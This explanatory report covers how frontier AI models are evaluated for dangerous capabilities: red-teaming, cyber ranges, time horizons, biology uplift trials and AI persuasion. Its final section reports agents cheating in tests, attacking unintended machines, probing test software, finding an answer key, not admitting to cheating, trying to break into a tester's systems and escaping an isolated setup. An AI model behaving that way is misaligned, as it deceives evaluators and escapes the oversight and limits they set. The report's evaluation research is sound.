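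Red-teaming is well suited to finding dangers because one verified success shows that an ability exists or that a safeguard can fail. A single such case can overturn a claim of safety based on a thousand harmless answers.

Red-teaming results are hard to verify because a plan can look convincing but contain a fatal error, and some of the skill may come from the red-teamer. Anthropic's experts rated the catastrophic scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible. The company's STEM fellows worked under similar instructions, but their plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to draw on their own subject knowledge to get useful answers. The experts' success is therefore good evidence of what the model can do with a specialist guiding it, but measuring how much it helps a novice requires a controlled trial.

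Red-teaming results also depend on who decides what counts as a success. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no working end-to-end exploit but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy allowed the requests involved. That may be a reasonable reading, but Anthropic was interpreting its own policy, so readers need to see both the 11 breaks reported and the zero that remained after Anthropic's review.

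If a red team finds nothing, that result means little without a record of how hard the team tried and where it looked. Making many attempts doesn't guarantee a broad search. In one early Anthropic exercise, crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks, but some workers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. If there is a 50% chance that nobody has searched the area where a danger lies, more attempts elsewhere don't lower that chance.

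Anthropic's main conclusion about biology and chemistry was that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. This relies partly on such a null result, since no expert gave the model an uplift score of 4. Anthropic describes the scoring of these sessions in detail but doesn't give their total hours.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what to report. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led a company to withhold the model. Only three published specific examples, and none gave its complete cost. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

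Releasing a model after red-teaming isn't necessarily a failure, since the developer may have fixed the problems. But companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had fixed them. Much of the research also has limited relevance to dangerous capabilities, because 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech.

The same review contains strong evidence for red-teaming. In all six exercises, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues wanted developers to keep using red-teaming alongside other evaluations and to report at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what they did about the findings, and which other tests they ran.

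Some reports now come closer to this standard. Anthropic published the hours and request counts for the Trajectory Labs test, and the scoring rubrics for its expert exercise. Companies also bring in independent teams. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing. Independent teams have fewer conflicts of interest, but they usually can't stop a release, and they depend on the developer for access.

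*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably cannot replace rare specialists, but objects that this judgement depends heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the biological and chemical evidence. It recommends more experts, new automated tests and, at a minimum, a third party who can examine the unpublished data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that the field concentrates on technical flaws in models and neglects much of what red-teaming meant in other fields.

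Even with better reporting, red-teaming needs people who can judge the model's answers. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to get harder as models improve, because red-teamers will need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous output. Anthropic saw a related problem in an exercise on a harmless stand-in task, defending crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Five teams, each with a biologist and help from a language-model expert, used a model to write a plan. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. But the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model hadn't flagged, and a red team without a plant-disease specialist might have missed it too.

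## What do tests of agents in simulated environments add?

In a simulated environment, an agent has to carry out its plan, and software can check whether the plan worked. When a test asks only for a written plan, an expert has to judge it and can miss errors. Simulated environments suit cybersecurity better than biology, because a simulated network can run the same programs as a real one, while a biological procedure still needs a laboratory.

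### From questions to networks

Testers measure hacking ability with questions, puzzles and simulated networks. A model can answer a question set, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP, without running any commands, so the score doesn't show whether the model can use a tool, understand an error message and try another approach.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, an agent has to find a hidden string of text, the "flag", usually by exploiting one flaw in a small practice system. AISI sorts its puzzles by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight typically require more than ten years in the field. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos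 Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The puzzles leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. The agent knows that a flaw exists and can stop once it has the flag. A real intruder may have to choose among many machines, move between them and use information found hours earlier. In April 2025 the security training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI and human teams. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy puzzles, about as well as the humans, but did far worse on the final puzzles, which had several steps.

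Models have improved a lot since then, but not equally in every skill. On Irregular's single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but 52% at evasion, where it scored almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill at evasion doesn't affect a model's score on a puzzle if nobody is monitoring for intruders.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. It tests whether the agent can combine its skills over a long period. The agent often starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the initial break-in, and many ranges have no defenders.

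### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

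AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in 10 attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best results were 6 and 7 complete attacks in 10 attempts.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The results on The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. But the later version also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had failed to finish it.

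It can also be hard to tell why an agent stopped. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the model's progress whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The earlier Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, which focuses on systems that control industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. Its failure therefore isn't evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

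AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software and didn't penalize agents for actions that would set off alarms. CAISI adds that the range deliberately includes an attack path, so the agent is looking for a route that exists.

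### Why test the whole chain?

Success rates for separate steps can mislead even in a four-step task, and over a longer chain small differences in reliability have large effects. If an agent has a 97% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, its chance of completing them all is:

0.97³² ≈ 38%

If the agent can notice a failure and retry once at each step, the answer changes completely:

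| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps with no retries | Chance with one retry at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and can recover from its mistakes does better than one that gets 99% right and can't recover. A tester who measured only the separate steps might not notice the difference between 95% and 99%, because an agent with a 95% success rate has about a 60% chance of passing ten attempts in a row.

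An agent may lose only a little time to a wrong command, but crashing a machine could end the attack. If a range has no alarms, an agent can carry on after mistakes that could have alerted defenders, so its results may overstate how well it would do against a company that monitors its network.

An attack can also work by itself but fail as part of a chain, for example when a network rule blocks a connection it needs (*RangeFactory*, 2026). *RangeFactory* describes software that joins single-flaw practice systems into larger networks and checks that an attack can run all the way through. The software produced 1,148 of these networks from 287 different attack chains. Frontier agents were much better at the early break-ins than at continuing the attack across several machines.

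A large automated collection of ranges also gives more data for estimating trends, though its individual networks may be less realistic than those that experts build by hand. In May 2026, AISI had only two ranges, too few to estimate a trend.

### Adding defences

A range can be made more realistic by having another agent defend it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents had success rates of 41% to 100% on undefended ranges, but 0% to 55% when defending agents were present. In one military scenario, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

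These results show that scores on undefended ranges can poorly predict how an agent performs against an active defender. They don't show how well a human security team would do. The researchers also gave every defender the same general instructions, so better preparation might have stopped more attacks.

AISI's Zero Energy, which took five months to build, simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate areas for ordinary business, administration and research. It has stronger security but no active defenders. Its machines run automated protection, and AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find. The agent starts without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research area.

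Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. In December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The five hours in Engadget's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

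Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%. But all the runs used the same network, so they provide much less evidence about how often the model would succeed on other well-secured networks. In Irregular's September tests, GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. Both findings could be correct, because the targets were different.

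The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could make the models more successful. However, an error in the router's settings let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation. The network was therefore easier to attack than the one AISI had meant to build, and the results are a lower bound on what the models could do to that easier network.

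The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. But it said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result is most worrying for organisations with no one watching their networks. AISI plans to strengthen the next version and start some agents outside the network and others inside it. This should show separately how well agents can get in and what they can do afterwards.

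### What is METR's time horizon?

A cyber range shows how an agent does on one long attack. METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks, mostly in software engineering, by asking how long each task would take a skilled person. METR calculates it roughly as follows:

1. It times people with relevant skills on the tasks, and estimates the times it can't measure.
2. It runs the model on each task several times.
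3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

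*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is always 50%. If a model had a time horizon of one hour and *b* were 1, the curve would predict that it succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A user who needed 80% reliability could therefore use this model only for tasks of up to 15 minutes.

The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people, so it doesn't show how long the model itself can work. It is also an average over particular tasks, so a model may fail at some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that take people all day.

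To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By May 2026 it was running out of them, because only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. The estimates also depend on how METR counts runs in which a model cheats.

AISI has had the same problem with its cyber time horizon, for which it now emphasises the 80% point. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

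Testers can't find the point where a model's success rate falls to 80% if the model almost never fails. This is partly why AISI keeps the token budget small. The small budget makes comparisons over time possible, but it understates what an attacker with more money could do. Testers who want to know the most a model can do need longer tasks and people willing to spend days completing them.

The rate of growth is better supported than the latest individual scores. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. It is reassuring that different tasks gave similar estimates, but both estimates use a similar method and depend on a small number of models.

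### Do small changes of method matter?

Results from simulated environments would be much less useful if they depended on minor details of the set-up. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an international network of government testing bodies tested whether they do. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two openly released models on 40 puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode, changing one setting at a time. They normally gave each model ten attempts per puzzle.

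| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | This had the largest effect; Cybench was much harder |
| The instructions to the agent | No significant effect on success |
| Access to one tool | No significant effect on success, but agents used far more tokens |
| The token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's output is | Higher values hurt Model E but not Model F |

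As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on InterCode, but its average score fell by 39%. (The full report's figures show that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature, although AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, says it was Model F.) The testers recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before running the full test.

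Earlier joint exercises had found that small changes could have large effects, and this one doesn't refute that. It covered only two models, and its estimates had wide margins of error. The change of tools was also quite mild, because agents without the tool for running Python programs could still run Python from the command line. AISI later found that newer models benefit much more from extra tokens.

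Chance considerably affected the results. Model E solved 49% of the InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model F did so with 57%. A tester who ran each puzzle once could easily have misjudged which ones a model could solve.

The exercise also included tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. These were much harder to mark than tests in which an agent must find a hidden string, or flag, because no flag could show whether an agent had behaved safely. The testers had two other models judge the agents' behaviour. The models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

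Even so, a fault in the environment can make a puzzle score misleading. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One InterCode puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, an agent couldn't download a file from the internet, and both models failed all ten attempts. These problems probably made the models look weaker than they were, but the failures are still some evidence of limited ability, because more capable agents might have found a way around them. The router error in Zero Energy helped the agents instead, so testers need to examine successful runs as carefully as failed ones.

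## Does the model help people do what they could not do alone?

A cyber range tests what an agent can do by itself. In biology, a person usually has to do the laboratory work, so testers also need to know how much further that person gets with a model's help. They measure this with an uplift trial, an experiment in which only some participants are allowed to use a model.

The researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about, often novices with a little scientific education, and assign them to groups at random so that the groups have similar skill and motivation on average. The comparison group should have the resources a person without the model would have, especially internet search. Otherwise, the measured effect of the model will include help that anyone could find online. The people who judge the results shouldn't know which group a participant was in, a precaution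 called blinding. Participants do know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may explain some of the difference between the groups.

If *H* is the average result of the comparison group and *Hₘ* is the average result of the group with the model, the uplift ratio is:

*U* = *Hₘ* / *H*

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. The model's own score can't replace either score in the ratio, because users may not ask for what the model knows, or may already be able to find it elsewhere. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring scales. However, if the outcome is a score out of 100%, *U* can't exceed 1/*H*, so a comparison group that scores 25% limits the measured uplift to fourfold, however good the model is.

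### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the latest models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not chatbots or AI search summaries. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

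The tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who measured the samples saw only codes.

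Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
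| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **Main outcome** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a statistical analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that the models help at all at 85.5%.

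The researchers also tracked how far each person got, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A few people who start well can therefore put their group ahead at every step that follows. Still, this result and the combined estimate together suggest that the models helped modestly, mainly with getting started and making partial progress.

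### Could the trial have detected a doubling?

The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would achieve the main outcome. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were much harder than they expected.

If models doubled the chance of completion, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the expected result would be about ten successes in the model group and five in the internet group. With groups of this size, that difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.14, well above the usual limit of 0.05. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to get below that limit.

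Both numbers also vary by chance. To find the trial's power, its probability of detecting the effect, we add up the probabilities of all the results that would have been significant:

power = Σ *P*(*a* successes among 77) × *P*(*b* successes among 76) ≈ 29%

The sum covers every pair of *a* and *b* for which the researchers' test gives *p* ≤ 0.05. Hong and colleagues report a power of about 36% for a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect. By either figure, the trial was more likely to miss a doubling than to detect it. A trial would need about 380 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

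The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised completion fivefold, to 33%, the trial would have had about a 99% chance of detecting it. About 95% of the people with models failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory.

### Trials of written work

Earlier trials asked people to answer questions or write plans, which is cheaper and safer. Vaccaro and colleagues list the public ones, including these:

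| Trial | Participants | Written task | Uplift ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people, 25 per group | Research questions about creating a biological threat | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, 2025, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025, on Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.5 | Yes |

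RAND, an American research organisation, gave some teams only the internet and others the internet plus a model from the summer of 2023. The study had so few teams that it could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI ran a bigger trial, which scored answers on accuracy, completeness and innovation, and recorded how long people took.

Anthropic also used separate groups and found a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, half its risk threshold of 5. In the same set of results, Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a ratio of 1.5, neither of them significant. But in Anthropic's earlier trial of the same kind of planning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a significant ratio of 2.1. The choice of participants, or chance, may change the ratio as much as a new model does, so the rise from 0.94 to 2.5 can't be attributed to progress in AI alone.

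Amazon ran a much larger trial, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In the trial, 527 people with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan with a search engine and then revised it with the model. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

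An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical trials, experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better, but the plans did not improve enough to count. This is good evidence that a model can teach well without adding much to what people can find through a search engine. After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further and added new filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when Amazon retested it.

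For models released in 2026, Reflection AI ran a small study comparing novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. This is weak evidence because every participant had a model and, as the company acknowledges, the results aren't statistically significant.

### Why do written and laboratory results differ?

The best comparison with the laboratory trial is a study of written and computer-based tasks that also used models from mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices up to 13 hours for a task. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), while the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task was 1.42. Novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet on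 three of the four question sets with an expert baseline.

One reason is that a model can do most of a written task itself. Several of the question sets were standard biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants could copy the model's answers. Participants in the laboratory had to keep samples free of contamination and judge by eye whether cells were healthy, which a model could not do for them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because such skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

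Laboratory work also exposes errors that someone reading the models' answers might miss. When participants assembled DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences or materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. A novice may not know enough to notice such a mistake or ask the right follow-up question.

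Scoring also affects the results. A written plan can earn partial credit, while the main laboratory outcome required success at three difficult tasks. If a model helped someone get 60% of the way instead of 20%, their written plan would score higher, but the laboratory outcome would not change.

The laboratory result isn't necessarily closer to the real risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial couldn't measure whether a model helps someone obtain them. Anthropic's planning trial covered acquisition, but it couldn't show whether the plans would work. If acquisition stops most attackers, a written trial might be more relevant even though less realistic.

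### Can a model persuade better than people?

Persuasion is easier to study, because researchers can measure the outcome itself without causing serious harm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The first results came out in June 2026.

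In the experiments on political views, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Effect on views, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
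|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

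Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims, so false claims may also persuade people.

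In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a persuader they knew and trusted might have done better.

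The study compares AI persuaders with human persuaders, so it shows what a campaign could gain by replacing people with AI in text conversations. The experiments didn't include a group of people who used AI to draft their messages, and a campaigner who did that might gain more or less.

### How could uplift trials improve?

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition can reveal when users get worse results with a model than it produces by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so better-trained users would probably have shown more uplift. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although the work included judging samples by eye. Researchers could test the effect of training by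 giving some participants much more of it.

They also want trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. The laboratory trial met that standard, but it was far too small to reliably detect a doubling, which could also be serious if many people were trying to cause harm. Researchers therefore need to justify the smallest effect they want to detect before they can say how many participants they need.

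If a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test whether the uplift is below a limit fixed in advance. The interval for the laboratory trial's main outcome ends at 2.62, so the result is evidence against a fivefold increase in completion but doesn't rule out a doubling.

They also warn against strict corrections for multiple comparisons, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues used such a correction and required improvement in both new and revised plans. This makes their radiological finding more convincing, but their failure to find material uplift in the other fields less reassuring.

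The slowness of these trials is harder to fix. The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and its results came out six months after it ended. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from a weighted sum of its benchmark scores, with the weights estimated from earlier trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift was worrying. This could save a lot of time, but there isn't yet enough data to estimate the weights well. Only five of the nine entries in their list of trials include an uplift ratio, and those trials used different tasks.

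The hardest problem is that researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless surrogate tasks. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so participants never carried out one continuous process. This made the trial safer, but it also meant that participants didn't have to deal with the results of their own earlier mistakes. A harmless procedure may also have better public tutorials than a dangerous one, which would help the comparison group and make the model look less useful than it would be to an attacker.

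Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks by features such as the expertise, time and materials they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their full procedure would measure uplift on both the dangerous task and its harmless surrogate, but researchers are trying to avoid testing the dangerous task. They could instead test the method on pairs of safe tasks, but they would still have to assume that it works for dangerous ones. The standard for a good match also needs to be stricter. In the main text's example, the surrogate must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but a correlation of 0.25 is enough in the appendix, and that explains only about 6%.

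## What if the tested agent breaks the rules?

Hong and colleagues could bar half of their novices from using chatbots. An agent with a command line and many hours to work is harder to keep to the rules, because it may finish a task in ways its testers never intended. It may then pass without the skill the test was built to measure, which is called a false pass. It may also harm people outside the test.

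### How often do agents cheat?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or acting outside its scope to reach a goal by an unintended shortcut. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. AISI's cyber tasks require hacking, but each one limits what the agent may attack.

AISI ran five models 475 times each and used another language model to check the full record of every run for cheating. All five models tried to cheat in roughly 8% to 14% of their runs, though nobody had prompted them to. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

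Some agents searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer.

The true rates may be higher, because the monitor misses some cases. If it flags a share *d* of all runs, catches a share *s* of the runs with cheating, and never flags an honest run, then:

true rate of cheating = *d* / *s*

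If a monitor flags 10% of runs and catches 80% of cheating, the true rate of cheating would be 12.5%. AISI checked its monitor against examples of cheating that people had found, but this check can't measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that people also fail to recognise.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Testers therefore have to examine the agent's actions as well as its explanation.

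An attempt to cheat produces a false pass only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. The review takes time, though, and AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

### How much can cheating change a result?

In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

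A tester can count such runs as failures, leave them out or count them as successes. To see why the choice matters so much, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It passes 45 honestly, passes 35 by cheating and fails 20. METR's curve can be rearranged to give the time horizon *h* from the success rate *P* on tasks of length *t*:

*h* = *t* × (*P* / (1 − *P*))^(1/*b*)

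If *b*, the steepness of the curve, is 0.5, the results are:

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 45% | About 11 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 69% | 81 hours |
| As success | 80% | 256 hours |

The success rate less than doubles, but the time horizon becomes 24 times as long, because on such a shallow curve a modest change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. These numbers are invented, and METR fits its curve to tasks of many lengths, but a shallow curve can make its estimates sensitive too.

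Each of the three methods can be wrong. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Leaving out the runs with cheating is fair only if models cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with a skill it may not have used. METR's two higher figures are also above 16 hours, where it considers its estimates unreliable, so they are weak evidence that the model can do tasks that long.

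An agent can also get a false pass without breaking any explicit rule. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found the answer key to BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. A model asked to search the web might reasonably treat an answer key as one more source. But an answer taken from it doesn't show that the model can piece together an obscure fact from scattered pages, so the tester shouldn't count it as a pass.

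### Is cheating evidence of a dangerous ability?

Real attackers don't follow rules, so marking a hacking agent down for breaking them can seem odd. In one AISI test, a set-up error made the task impossible. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which triggered a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak, but said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A tester who recorded only that the agent failed the task would have missed much stronger evidence about its hacking ability.

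On the other hand, an agent that copies a published solution has shown only that it can search the internet, and a real company doesn't publish instructions for breaking into its own network. An agent that gets the answer from badly designed scoring software has also used a shortcut that exists only in the test.

Cheating is therefore evidence of a dangerous ability if the shortcut required that ability and a similar shortcut could exist in a real attack. Even a false pass sets the kind of lower bound that Barnett and Thiergart describe, but only on the skill the agent used. For the impossible task, the tester should record no result for the intended skill and report the attack on the testing systems separately.

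### What happened in 2026?

In three sets of tests in 2026, agents affected real people or organisations while trying to complete a task.

| Tester | What the test was set up to measure | Internet access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its models' cyber abilities, with fewer restrictions than usual | Meant to be isolated | Agents found a way out |
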